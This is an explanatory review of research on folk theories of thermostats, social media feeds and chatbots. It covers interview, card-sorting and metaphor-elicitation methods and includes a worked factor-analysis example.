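# Folk Theories of Algorithms and AI, and the Metaphors Used to Uncover Them

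## What is a folk theory, and why look for it in metaphors?

A folk theory is a person's informal, intuitive explanation of why a system behaves as it does. People who use a ranked social media feed, a chatbot or an image generator cannot inspect the software behind it, a problem researchers call opacity. They still have to decide what to post and which answers to trust, so they rely on their own explanations, such as that Facebook favours the friends whose posts you comment on, or that a chatbot looks up its answers. Since about 2015, researchers who study how people use computers have collected these explanations through interviews, card-sorting tasks, focus groups and unfinished sentences such as "AI is like ___ because ___". They took the concept from anthropology and cognitive science, where one of the clearest early examples was about home heating.

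### Two theories of a thermostat

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, asked what people in Michigan thought happened when they turned up the thermostat. Thermostats suited an anthropological study because nobody has to study them at school, so people pass on ideas about them by word of mouth. Many people also adjust one more than once a day, and a machine can record every adjustment. Kempton interviewed 30 households about energy in general, then held eight interviews with 12 people about comfort and thermostats. He also had hourly records of thermostat settings that Princeton researchers had gathered over two years in 26 New Jersey townhouses.

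He found two theories. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room temperature and switches the furnace on or off to keep the room at the setting. The furnace runs at one constant speed, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace puts out, the way a tap controls water, so a higher setting warms the house faster.

Suppose two people come home to identical houses at 58°F, and each wants 68°F. Each furnace can raise the temperature by five degrees an hour. The person who holds the feedback theory sets the dial to 68, and the furnace shuts off after two hours. The person who holds the valve theory sets the dial to 85 to heat the house faster, planning to turn it down later. The furnace runs no harder at that setting, so this house also takes two hours to reach 68. If the owner then turns the dial down to 68, both houses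 have used the same amount of fuel. If the owner forgets, the furnace keeps heating the house towards 85.

Engineers side with the feedback theory because the thermostat contains a temperature-activated switch and nothing that could vary the flow of heat. But Kempton found that the valve theory still works well in practice. Someone who comes in from the cold will feel cold for a while even after the air reaches 68 degrees, because their clothes and skin are still chilled and the walls and furniture are colder than the air. Setting the dial higher and then turning it back is more comfortable, and the valve theory recommends doing this. The theory also correctly implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat to the outside. People who hold only the feedback theory can get this wrong. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no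 saving in turning the heat down at night, because the furnace would have to warm every object in the house again by morning. Kempton thought that converting everybody to the feedback theory might therefore waste more energy than it saved.

He estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He based this estimate on small samples. Two of his 12 informants gave the theory in full and at least three gave it in part. In Wales, 62% of the residents of 38 new houses thought a thermostat turned up full would warm a cold house quicker. Between 24% and 46% of 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, said they would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted.

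People's theories predict their behaviour less reliably than the sofa example suggests. In one of the New Jersey houses, somebody changed the setting nearly every hour of the waking day. Kempton attributed this to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed that household, and he acknowledged that a disagreement over the temperature could produce the same pattern. His best informant, a well-educated man in his thirties called Bill, was sure that a high setting heated the house faster, but he sometimes avoided one because it felt "sinful". On those evenings he used the thermostat as someone who held the feedback theory would.

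### Folk theory and its neighbours

Kempton calls these beliefs "folk" because a social group shares them and because people acquire them from everyday experience or from each other, whereas specialists get theirs from scientific literature and controlled experiments. He calls them "theories" because they use abstractions that fit many similar situations, allow predictions and guide what people do. Bill's version qualifies as a theory because he applied the same idea to electric mixers, water taps and the accelerator of a car, and considered light switches a different sort of control. A folk theory can be correct under this definition. Kempton also counts the feedback theory as one, even though heating engineers consider it simplified but essentially correct.

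The word "theory" may suggest that people's beliefs are more orderly than they are. Andrea diSessa, who studied how students reason about physics, argued that such beliefs are loose collections of fragments that people apply as situations bring them to mind. Kempton thought the beliefs in his interviews were more connected than that, but conceded that the word might suggest too much consistency. Bill's answers give evidence for both views. When Kempton asked him about his parents' furnace, which went on and off in the night with nobody touching it, Bill supposed that some sophisticated thermostats might regulate themselves. Seven months later he told Kempton, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me." He had since forgotten the theory and had probably gone back to his old habits. An interviewer can evidently produce a theory as well as find one, and this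 could also happen when a researcher asks someone to explain a feed or a chatbot.

Research on feeds uses a slightly wider definition. In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) adopt a definition of folk theories as the intuitive, informal theories that individuals develop to explain what a technological system does and what follows from it. A social group no longer has to share the theory, so a belief that only one user holds still counts. They keep Kempton's emphasis on use, so a theory is good enough for someone if it helps them reach a goal. Experts can have folk theories as well. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) applies the term to slogans such as "just autocomplete", which researchers and policymakers repeat while also knowing the technical account.

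Three other terms turn up in the same literature, and writers do not always distinguish them. A mental model is a more mechanical picture of a system's parts and steps, which a person can run in their head to predict what the system will do. Someone with a mental model of a thermostat can picture a sensor, a switch and a furnace, and work out what happens when a window blows open. DeVito and colleagues describe folk theories as closely related to mental models but less formal and less mechanistic, more like guiding beliefs about a whole system. This distinction is a convention that not all researchers follow. Kempton listed mental models among the names that other researchers gave to much the same thing, and the later British study *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* applies that term to his valve and feedback theories.

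Algorithm awareness means only knowing that software filters or orders a feed. A user can have it without any theory of how the software does so. DeVito and colleagues point out that awareness alone gives people little to act on. Someone who wants colleagues, but not an aunt, to see a post needs some idea of what the software responds to.

The algorithmic imaginary is broader than a folk theory. Bucher (2017), in *The algorithmic imaginary*, coined the term for how people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms, and for what those imaginings make possible. She opens with Jessa, who was sleeping on a leaking air mattress when an advertisement for air mattresses appeared in her Facebook feed. Jessa knew that companies track clicks, but the advertisement still unsettled her. The imaginary includes that feeling, as well as beliefs about how an algorithm ought to behave. Another participant,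 annoyed by a feed full of celebrities, conservative news and her ex-boyfriend, thought the software should be able to do better. Bucher does not use the term to mean a false belief. She also argues that people's reactions help shape the algorithm, because what they do in response to a feed becomes data for the algorithm.

### How a feed and a chatbot work

A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes how a feed algorithm selects candidate posts from a large pool, scores each one for the particular viewer, and assembles the feed, spreading out authors and topics and adding advertisements. To score a post, models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The ranking of posts can depend on which action is considered. In Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), a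 user called Juan may be more likely to "like" a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. Most platforms combine the probabilities mainly through a weighted sum and then sort the posts from highest score to lowest, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The social network X, formerly Twitter, published its weights in August 2026. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the model predicts a 30% chance that a viewer will like a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a copied link. The photo scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.001 × 20 = 0.27. If the chances for a guide to tenants' rights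 are 6%, 3% and 2%, it scores 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.58. The guide therefore ranks above the photo, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo.

People misread the weights even after they were published. X's code gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of minus 234, so people claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone who went through the code with the help of AI, explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post. The formula does not count the likes or reports the post already has. The sum is then adjusted in several ways. For example, a second post from the same account keeps only 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%.

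A reader of the code also can't work out why a given post appeared. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of an earlier release, in 2023, that the ranking depends on models that learn from users' past engagement, and that the company had released neither those models nor the data. The numbers also change. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X's owner had announced two more changes to its recommendations. Other platforms have other targets. YouTube, for example, combines a prediction of how long someone will watch a video with a judgement of how much that person will value it.

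A chatbot is a product that a company builds around a large language model (LLM), a model that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Lin describes how it is trained and used. Developers first run the model over a large collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to the word or fragment that actually comes next. They then adjust the weights further using sample answers and people's ratings of the model's replies. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the product. Given a question, the model computes probabilities for the next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If somebody asks for the time of the last train to Leeds, the model on its own can only continue the text in a way that fits, perhaps with a plausible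 time and perhaps with a statement that it cannot know. If the product includes web search, the software can fetch the timetable and add it to the text from which the model continues. The weights hold compressed, imperfect information from the training text, and the current conversation is available for as long as it fits into the model's input. Some products also store notes or old chats elsewhere and insert them into later conversations. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, the software has usually added such a note to the model's input without changing the weights.

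### Metaphor as a way in

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that metaphor is as much a part of thought and action as of language. They defined its essence as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another" (quoted in McClintock, Ison and Armson's 2004 review, *Conceptual Metaphors*). The thing being understood is called the target, and the more familiar thing is called the source. For example, people talk about understanding as though it were a building, with foundations to lay and build on, mostly without noticing that they are using a metaphor.

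McClintock and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Donald Schön of how a metaphor can change what people notice. A team had developed a paintbrush with synthetic bristles, but it applied paint unevenly. Somebody remarked that a paintbrush is a kind of pump, and the team began to see the spaces between the bristles, which they had ignored, as channels through which paint could flow. Only some features of a pump carried over, chiefly the channels and the pushing of liquid through them, while others, such as a motor, did not. Every metaphor highlights some aspects of its target and hides others. Schön cautioned that seeing one thing as another gives a different understanding, not necessarily a better one.

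The metaphor "AI is a librarian" highlights several things that are true of a chatbot: you can ask a question in ordinary words, the answer draws on far more text than you could read, and you can ask a follow-up. It also implies that the answer already exists, because a librarian fetches existing books and can tell you when the library does not have one. An LLM without a search tool composes its answer fragment by fragment, and Lin warns that people who picture it as a giant lookup table will assume that any output is copied text. Someone who thinks of AI as a librarian has no reason to expect it to invent sources, as it did in the American case Mata v. Avianca, where court papers cited earlier rulings that AI had made up. The metaphor fits better when the chatbot searches the web and links to what it finds. How much the metaphor hides therefore depends on which chatbot the speaker has in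 mind, and the word "librarian" alone does not specify that.

Kempton was already using metaphors as evidence. Drawing partly on Lakoff and Johnson's methods, he looked for comparisons in people's ordinary talk. A Michigan farmer said of the furnace that once the house was warm "she'll kick off automatically", and from remarks like this Kempton inferred the picture behind the feedback theory, in which a little person with a switch feels the cold and turns the furnace on. When Kempton asked Bill how a thermostat worked, Bill said he could not describe it technically. Asked instead to explain it in relation to what he did with it, he answered at once that "it's like stepping on the gas pedal": the harder you push, the more power comes out. Although the dial looks nothing like a pedal, Bill applied the same relation between pushing and power to it. That relation contains the valve theory, including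 its prediction that a higher setting heats the house faster. Bill still called himself ignorant about such devices.

The direct question is even harder to answer about a feed or a chatbot. Bill could have opened his thermostat and found a switch, but a Facebook user sees only the posts and, as DeVito and colleagues observe, has very little information about the system that chose them. Many people asked how an algorithm works will say, sincerely, that they have no idea. Making a comparison is easier because they need to understand only the thing they compare the algorithm to. The comparison may still reveal what they believe the system responds to and whose interests it serves, but researchers have to infer those beliefs and can get them wrong. Kempton had to find his metaphors in hours of conversation. Later researchers began to ask for them directly, a method known as metaphor elicitation.

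## How do interviews draw out beliefs about a feed?

Kempton could ask people how a thermostat worked because everyone he spoke to knew they had one. Many Facebook users did not know that software chose which posts they saw, and asking them how the algorithm decided would have revealed that it existed. The first researchers to interview people about feeds also had to give them something to talk about. One team built a tool that showed people the posts they had been missing. Another wrote people's own ideas on index cards and asked them to put the cards in order. Later researchers adapted these interviews for other platforms and eventually for chatbots.

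### Showing people what their feed left out

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They set quotas so that the group would roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. Participants were 18 to 64 years old. Only five were students, although 21 of the 40 studied or worked at the University of Illinois.

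Before mentioning any filter, the interviewers asked whether participants ever adjusted their News Feed through the settings and whether they missed posts they would have liked to see. They also asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) believed it would, because they thought Facebook showed them everything their friends posted. When they missed something, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The participants were not a random sample and the study is now more than ten years old, so the percentage is a poor guide to Facebook users today. Even with a random sample of 40, the true share of unaware users at the time could have been anywhere from about 47% to 76%.

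The other 15 knew that Facebook filtered the feed, and most had worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw far more of some friends than of others. One had over 900 friends and felt that only about 30 ever appeared. Seven reasoned that there was too much material on Facebook for anyone to see all of it. Only three had learned about the filter from the news or from other people.

Participants who were aware of the filter opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, and unaware participants opened it 7 times. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, probably because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post has reached. None of the six people who had never used the feed's settings were aware. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people need to engage actively with a feed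 to discover the filter. Awareness could also lead to engagement, since someone who already suspects a filter has a reason to look for the settings. The researchers acknowledged that only an experiment with a control group could establish the cause.

After these questions, the interviewers opened FeedVis, an application they had built for the study. It had collected up to a week of posts from the pages of all the participant's friends and compared them with the posts in the participant's feed. One screen showed every post in the left column, with the hidden ones on white, and the posts that Facebook had shown in the right column, on blue. Another screen sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed. The categories were "rarely shown" (at most 10%), "sometimes shown" (about half) and "mostly shown" (at least 90%). Participants could move friends and posts between the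 categories to build the feed they would have preferred.

Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by the length of the left-hand column. One compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. Eleven learned they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had thought certain friends never posted, and a few had thought a friend had left Facebook. The participant whose words became the paper's title had never seen a post from one friend and had concluded that they were not close. Nobody had asked Facebook users about this kind of mistake before, and a questionnaire about ranking factors would probably have missed it. It came up because participants were looking at particular friends' names and talking about them.

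Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw what Facebook had left out, especially posts by close friends and family. Nine thought Facebook should not choose for them. But when participants rebuilt their feeds, they moved only 17% of the posts on average, compared with 43% of the friends. Many of the hidden posts were birthday wishes and other exchanges between friends, which participants were happy to miss. By the end of the session, 21 had come to appreciate the filter.

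Two to six months later the researchers emailed everyone, and 30 people replied. Twenty-one said they had started to steer their feeds, mostly by changing settings or how they interacted with friends. Some liked fewer posts because each like had consequences, and others liked more so that they would keep seeing a friend's posts. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the News Feed as before. One said that getting no response to a post felt less personal, because friends might never have seen it. Six were less satisfied, and one person had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. These findings rely on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and a quarter of the participants did not reply.

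### Ten theories of the News Feed

The interviewers had asked people to think aloud while they explored FeedVis, and they kept the explanations for a later paper. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues, 2016) describes interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feed. The researchers call visible hints of what the software is doing "seams". An ordinary feed has none, because Facebook presents it as a single finished list. The white posts in the left-hand column of FeedVis are seams.

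The researchers identified ten folk theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* illustrates each with a participant's own words.

- The Personal Engagement Theory: the more you interact with a friend, the more of that friend's posts you see.
- The Global Popularity Theory: the more likes and comments a post gets from anyone, the more people see it.
- The Format Theory: the type of post matters. One user had found that plain text reached more people than a post with a photo or video.
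- The Narcissus Theory: you see more from friends who are like you, such as members of the same rugby group.
- The OC Theory (short for "original content"): a photo you upload yourself spreads more widely than one you share from another page.
- The Control Panel Theory: your settings and past choices decide what appears. One user had hidden the daily horoscope and thought that this was why similar posts had stopped.
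- The Theory of Loud and Quiet Friends: how often friends post affects how much of it gets through. One user reasoned that if Facebook showed everything, someone could bury other people's messages by posting the same thing over and over.
- The Eye of Providence Theory: Facebook is powerful, perceptive and ultimately unknowable. One user saw many liberal posts from friends and concluded that Facebook had detected his own politics.
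- The Fresh Blood Theory: you see more from people who have just become your friends.
- The Randomness Theory: Facebook shows a share of each friend's posts, perhaps 20%, and picks them by chance.

The list mixes different kinds of belief. Personal Engagement easily meets Kempton's requirements for a theory, since it predicts what will happen if you comment on a cousin's photos every day. Randomness implies only that the feed is unpredictable. The Eye of Providence is closer to an attitude towards Facebook than to an account of how the feed works.

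The researchers also asked participants how they would use their theories to control what appeared in their feeds. Participants turned to only two of the ten, Personal Engagement and Control Panel. Both involve actions a user can take, such as commenting on a post, hiding it or changing a setting. By contrast, someone who believes in Fresh Blood can do little with that belief except make new friends. The quotation in the paper's title comes from a participant who liked posts and then usually hid them to avoid hearing more about the subject. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to change their feeds. When asked how she would get her cousin's story to appear, one woman answered that if Facebook told her what to do, she would do it.

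This result applies to the tasks the researchers set, and people may act on other theories elsewhere. In the 2015 study, four participants had tried to influence what their friends saw, and some people would act on the Global Popularity Theory by commenting on their own posts, because they thought comments increased a post's reach.

The interviews would now be difficult to repeat. FeedVis depended on an interface through which Facebook let outside programs read a user's feed and friends' pages. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*, which the blogger warns is a rough record of a talk by one of the paper's co-authors, Facebook had withdrawn that interface, and Karahalios wanted such interfaces to be open so that people could build tools like FeedVis. The tool was also imperfect while it worked, because it counted a post as "shown" if Facebook had placed it in the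 feed, whether or not the user had scrolled far enough to see it. To check that this did not distort the comparison much, the researchers asked participants about randomly chosen posts from the "shown" column, and with few exceptions participants remembered them.

### Sorting cards

DeVito and colleagues wanted to know how people work out who will see what they post, and where their ideas about this come from. They held 28 interviews at a large university in the American Midwest, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The participants, aged 19 to 25, were students or other members of the university community. Each talked about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook for 12 people, Instagram for 10 and Twitter for 6.

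In the first part of the interview, participants recalled their posts, particularly those that had done badly or surprised them. They described the audience they had imagined for a post and the audience it got. An unexpected result makes a good starting point because the person has probably already wondered about it. For instance, someone whose holiday photo got three likes instead of the usual forty may have decided that they had posted it too late in the evening. Whenever a participant mentioned something that might affect who saw a post, the interviewer asked where the idea had come from and added it to a list.

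In the second part, the interviewer wrote each item from that list on a small index card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform would choose. Participants could use any layout and leave out any card. Most made either a ranked list or a simple flowchart. The interviewer then went through the cards one at a time, asking why the participant had put each one there and what supported that placement.

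After they had discussed every card, the interviewer gave the participant a second set. These cards named factors that earlier researchers had reported but the participant had not mentioned, such as trending content, celebrity status, location, time of posting, likes and comments. The participant revised the arrangement, using as many of the new cards as they liked, and the two discussed it again. Finally, participants laid out the system they would have preferred, but the paper does not report those layouts.

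DeVito and colleagues took several steps to keep participants from treating the interview as a test. The interviewers explained that there were no wrong answers and that they had no accurate model of the platform to compare answers with. If a participant asked whether an idea was right, the interviewers said they did not know. They introduced the second set of cards as things people often mention, without suggesting that Facebook, Twitter or Instagram used them.

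At least some participants felt free to reject a card. An exchange student from Singapore rejected location as a factor in Instagram's feed. Most of the student's friends were in Singapore and some were in the United States, but Instagram did not seem to favour those nearby.

### Where people said their theories came from

Most participants (89%) used information from the platform itself, such as whose posts kept appearing or what happened after they liked something. One had seen that their brother's Instagram suggestions were a mixture of cats and professional wrestling, and traced the wrestling to a single post he had liked long ago. Some drew conclusions from the buttons. A Facebook user reasoned that because every post had an option to see less content like it, the content of posts must affect the ranking.

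Half of the participants combined such observations with information from other sources, mainly friends, partners and the media. One person had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected Facebook's feed, and became convinced when her boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said so. Ideas about a feed can therefore pass through several people, as Kempton thought ideas about thermostats did, and come to seem confirmed even if nobody in the chain has better information than the others.

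DeVito and colleagues found a link between people's sources of information and their internet skills. Everyone who relied only on the platform scored above the group's average on a standard measure of web skills, and everyone who favoured outside sources scored below it. This may be because less skilled users find the platform harder to understand and need other people's help. One participant had tagged friends freely on Facebook until a friend phoned to complain and explained the privacy settings. But going by the percentages, at most three people used no information from the platform, so the pattern is worth testing on a larger group, as the researchers recommend for many of their findings.

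Participants usually combined their information into theories with several parts. One Instagram user believed that celebrities ranked highly because they made money for the company, that a post did better after a long break from posting, and that checking in at the same place as someone else helped. These beliefs came partly from observation and partly from assumptions about what a business would want. DeVito and colleagues considered such multi-part theories a departure from earlier research, in which a folk theory typically concerned one factor.

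They also judged how firmly people held their theories from how confident people said they were, how they described their posting and how consistently they sorted the cards. They classed 17 of the 28 theories (60.7%) as malleable and 8 (28.6%) as rigid, and could not classify the other three. One Facebook user with a malleable theory claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how the feed worked, and used three times as many factors in the second arrangement as in the first. Another presented a theory as fact but called it a guess as soon as the interviewer challenged it. People with rigid theories ignored the new cards or put them near the bottom. One person rejected every new card and repeatedly said they trusted their own observations. This group tended to rely on the platform and their own inferences, with little input from others.

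### How far to trust the answers

The participants in the card study were young and nearly all connected to one university. DeVito and colleagues checked that they were not heavy users with something like expert knowledge. Their use averaged 2.1 on a scale from 1 (weekly or less) to 6 (several times an hour). The researchers stopped recruiting when further interviews no longer produced new themes, which is the usual standard in this kind of research. This supports the claim that they had found the main kinds of source such people use, but the percentages are not a good guide to the population. The study also left out people who were new to social media. Eslami and colleagues used quotas to get a more varied group, but they too recruited in a single university town.

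A more serious difficulty is that people may invent a theory when someone asks for one, as Kempton's informant Bill believed he had done. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* gives good evidence of this. It reports that people who saw the seams could quickly develop theories, and it treats this as a benefit because designers could use seams to help people understand a system. But it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what people believed before they came to the laboratory. In the quotation that Quartz gives for the Fresh Blood Theory, the speaker suggests that a friend is in the "mostly shown" column perhaps because they became friends recently. The speaker might have come up with this theory only to explain the column, which was part of FeedVis.

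The researchers protected against this mainly by asking about the feed before they showed anyone the tool. They published separate scripts for the questions before, during and after. If someone says at the start that liking a friend's posts brings more of them, that belief cannot have come from seeing the tool. DeVito and colleagues relied on asking participants where their ideas came from. A participant who says she learned something from her boyfriend on a particular occasion probably did not make it up in the interview, though she may misremember the occasion. An idea supported only by "it must be" is more doubtful.

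The cards raise a similar worry, because a card that reads "location" suggests that location matters. The interviewers therefore began with the participants' own ideas and introduced others only after discussing the first arrangement, so analysts can separate what participants volunteered from what the researchers supplied. The second arrangement is harder to interpret. DeVito and colleagues took a willingness to add cards as one sign that a theory was malleable, but a polite person with no opinion about location might add the card too. Their 60.7% probably includes some people who had no settled theory to change. The strongest evidence for a real theory comes from participants such as the exchange student, who had a reason for refusing a card.

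The card task may also have made the theories look more complex than they were, since people asked to arrange a dozen cards will usually produce a theory with several parts. Eslami and colleagues asked people to explain particular friends and posts, then grouped the explanations into ten theories, each with one main idea. The same person could have given a one-factor theory in that study and a flowchart in the card study. DeVito and colleagues are probably right that people combine several ideas, since participants described doing so over years. But the number and order of the parts need not match anything a user has in mind while posting.

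Interviews are still hard to replace because the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. A survey would have recorded the confident participant's first answer and missed the admission that it was a guess. It would also have listed factors from the start, so researchers couldn't have told which ones the participant already had in mind.

DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Algorithm and the User*, an outline for a conference panel, that few researchers in the field had publicly considered how their methods differed. Some had interviewed people, others had used surveys, and others had collected tweets complaining about a change to Twitter. They also defined folk theories differently. One definition the panel listed required a folk theory to be causal, while another required only an informal idea that circulates among non-experts. An interviewer using the stricter definition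 might not have counted the Eye of Providence as a folk theory.

### Beyond the single interview

Later researchers kept the open questions but put them to different people over longer periods. The card study could show that someone revised a theory within an hour, but not what happens when a platform changes. In *Presenting the Self on Unstable Ground*, DeVito (2020) replaced the single interview with an online group of 25 everyday users, who took part in their own time. DeVito (2021) used a similar online community to study how LGBTQ+ users, who can face harassment or physical threats if they misjudge who will see a post, adapt their theories.

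Other researchers studied people who were not students. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) compares the influences that its participants named with the theories from the Facebook studies. It matches the belief that YouTube recommends what is similar to the Narcissus Theory, and the belief that psychological experts are involved to the Eye of Providence. Some of its other matches are loose. For example, it places "My Watch History" under Global Popularity, although a viewer's own history seems closer to Personal Engagement. The overlap suggests that the ten theories were not just a product of FeedVis, but its extent depends on how loosely one reads the categories.

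Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) held design workshops with 21 people diagnosed with mental illness. In design workshops, participants talk about a system and work on ideas for changing it. These participants also developed cause-and-effect explanations for what they experienced on social media.

In her dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems* (Eslamimehdiabadi, 2019), Eslami extended her work with seams to the filter that Yelp applies to customer reviews. She found that telling people more about how a review filter reached a decision helped them understand the decision but did not change whether they agreed with it. The participants in Champaign had never learned how Facebook's filter chose which posts to hide, but they had become more accepting of it after they saw the hidden posts, many of which they did not want.

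## What does completing "The News Feed is like a ___" reveal?

An interview about a feed can take 60 to 90 minutes, and the studies described so far each reached only a few dozen people. Completing a sentence takes about a minute, so researchers can ask thousands of people to do it. Respondents don't need a view on how Facebook ranks posts, only something to compare the News Feed to. The researcher then has to work out what they meant by the comparison. Market researchers and teacher trainers had faced that problem for years before anyone asked people what Facebook was like.

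### From photographs to unfinished sentences

Gerald Zaltman, later a professor at Harvard Business School, developed the Zaltman Metaphor Elicitation Technique, in which researchers interview customers about pictures the customers have chosen. Zaltman and Higie (1993), in *Seeing The Voice of the Customer*, presented it as a tool for companies that wanted to understand the metaphors and mental models behind their customers' behaviour. Before the interview, participants chose at least eight photographs or other images, from magazines, catalogues or their own albums, to represent their feelings about a topic such as loyalty, privacy or chocolate (Harvard Gazette, 2000). Someone preparing to talk about privacy might bring a picture of a garden fence, and the interviewer would ask how the fence related to privacy.

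The marketing study *Consumption experiences as escape* (2014) used the ZMET interview technique and lists its premises, including that thought is a pattern of neural activity and does not take place in words. If so, people can answer a direct question only with what they can put into words, and may express more through a picture. The method is slow, and Hancock and Foster warned in *Exploring the ZMET Methodology in Services Marketing* that it requires a competent interviewer. Drawing on 24 students' experiences at a British university, they thought it gave more depth than other interviews because the participant leads.

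Education researchers collected metaphors without using pictures or an interviewer. In Turkey, Saban, Kocbeker and Saban (2007), in *Prospective teachers' conceptions of teaching and learning revealed through metaphor analysis*, asked 1,142 trainee teachers to complete the sentence "A teacher is like... because..." with a single metaphor. A trainee might write that a teacher is like a gardener because every plant needs different care. Including "because" made trainees give a reason, which an interviewer would otherwise have had to ask for. The researchers sorted 64 valid metaphors into 10 themes. A later study, *Prospective Teachers' Metaphorical Conceptualizations of Learner* (2010), gave 2,847 trainees the prompt "A student is like ... because ..." and identified 98 images and 12 themes.

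### Four theories of two feeds

In *What's the Folk Theory?* (2017), Megan French and Jeff Hancock, communication researchers at Stanford University, brought metaphor elicitation to social media. They wanted to know which metaphors people hold for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter, and what attitudes and beliefs underlie them. In their first study, 3,375 people supplied metaphors through an elicitation method that French and Hancock described as novel. In the second, with 1,547 people, they used factor analysis to combine the metaphors into a few folk theories for each platform. The third, with 1,597 people, repeated the factor analysis and compared the theories by meaning. French and Hancock concluded that people hold the same four main theories about both platforms, in which the system is a "rational assistant", an "unwanted observer", a "transparent platform" or a "corporate black box".

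Three of the names are fairly easy to interpret. A rational assistant presumably works for the user and has sensible reasons for what it selects. An unwanted observer watches people who never invited it, and a corporate black box belongs to a company and hides its workings. A "transparent platform" could be one whose owner explains how it works, or one that people see straight through to their friends' posts. The second reading is more likely because the description of the wider project, Stanford University's *Folk Theories of Cyber-Social Systems and their Implications for Privacy*, gives as its example of a wrong folk theory the belief that the News Feed was an unfiltered window on friends' behaviour. Many people were surprised to learn otherwise from news coverage of an experiment in which Facebook manipulated the feed to study whether emotions spread between users. Twenty-five of the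 40 people interviewed in Champaign had also believed that the feed was more or less unfiltered.

The four theories differ in kind from the ten that came out of the FeedVis interviews. Judging by their names, they are about whose interests the software serves and how much of it a user can see, not about likes, comments, photographs or how often a friend posts, so they would not help someone predict whether a particular post will appear. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish metaphors for AI based on human roles, such as a friend or a psychotherapist, from others, such as Google's description of its search algorithm as a "robotic nose". Of the four theories, only the assistant and the observer are human roles. People have intentions, so someone who pictures an observer can feel spied on, while someone who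 pictures a platform has nobody to resent except perhaps the company.

### How factor analysis finds a theory

The Turkish researchers grouped their metaphors by theme. Factor analysis instead groups metaphors whose ratings rise and fall together across people, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying belief. In a small invented example, eight people rate how well four words describe the News Feed, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (perfectly).

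| | Spy | Stalker | Butler | Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Cara | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Dan | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Elif | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Femi | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Gina | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hugo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The average rating for every word is 5. To see whether "spy" and "stalker" go together, we can subtract 5 from each person's two ratings and multiply the results. Amy's give 4 × 2 = 8, and Hugo's give −4 × −2 = 8. Each of the other six people also gets 8, so the total is 64. If everyone had rated the two words identically, the total would have been 80. The correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, is 64/80 = 0.8, so people who think "spy" fits usually think "stalker" fits too.

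"Butler" and "secretary" also have a correlation of 0.8. For "spy" and "butler", Amy's product is 4 × 4 = 16 and Cara's is 4 × −4 = −16. The products for all eight people add up to 0, so the correlation is 0, as it is for the other three mixed pairs. Knowing that someone accepts "spy" therefore doesn't help you predict whether they accept "butler".

Two factors can account for this pattern, one affecting the ratings of "spy" and "stalker" and the other affecting "butler" and "secretary". A word's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. When two words share a single factor, their correlation is the product of their loadings. "Spy" and "stalker" have a correlation of 0.8, so if they depend on their factor equally, each has a loading of √0.8, or about 0.89. The factor then explains the square of the loading, or 80%, of the variation in each word's ratings. The remaining 20% is specific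 to that word, as when somebody accepts "spy" but finds "stalker" too strong.

A real analysis needs hundreds of people and many more words, and the researcher has to decide how many factors to keep and what to name them. The calculation here produces only loadings, so a person has to decide that "spy" and "stalker" stand for a watcher. A participant in French and Hancock's studies could therefore hold the theory of the "corporate black box" without ever having used those words.

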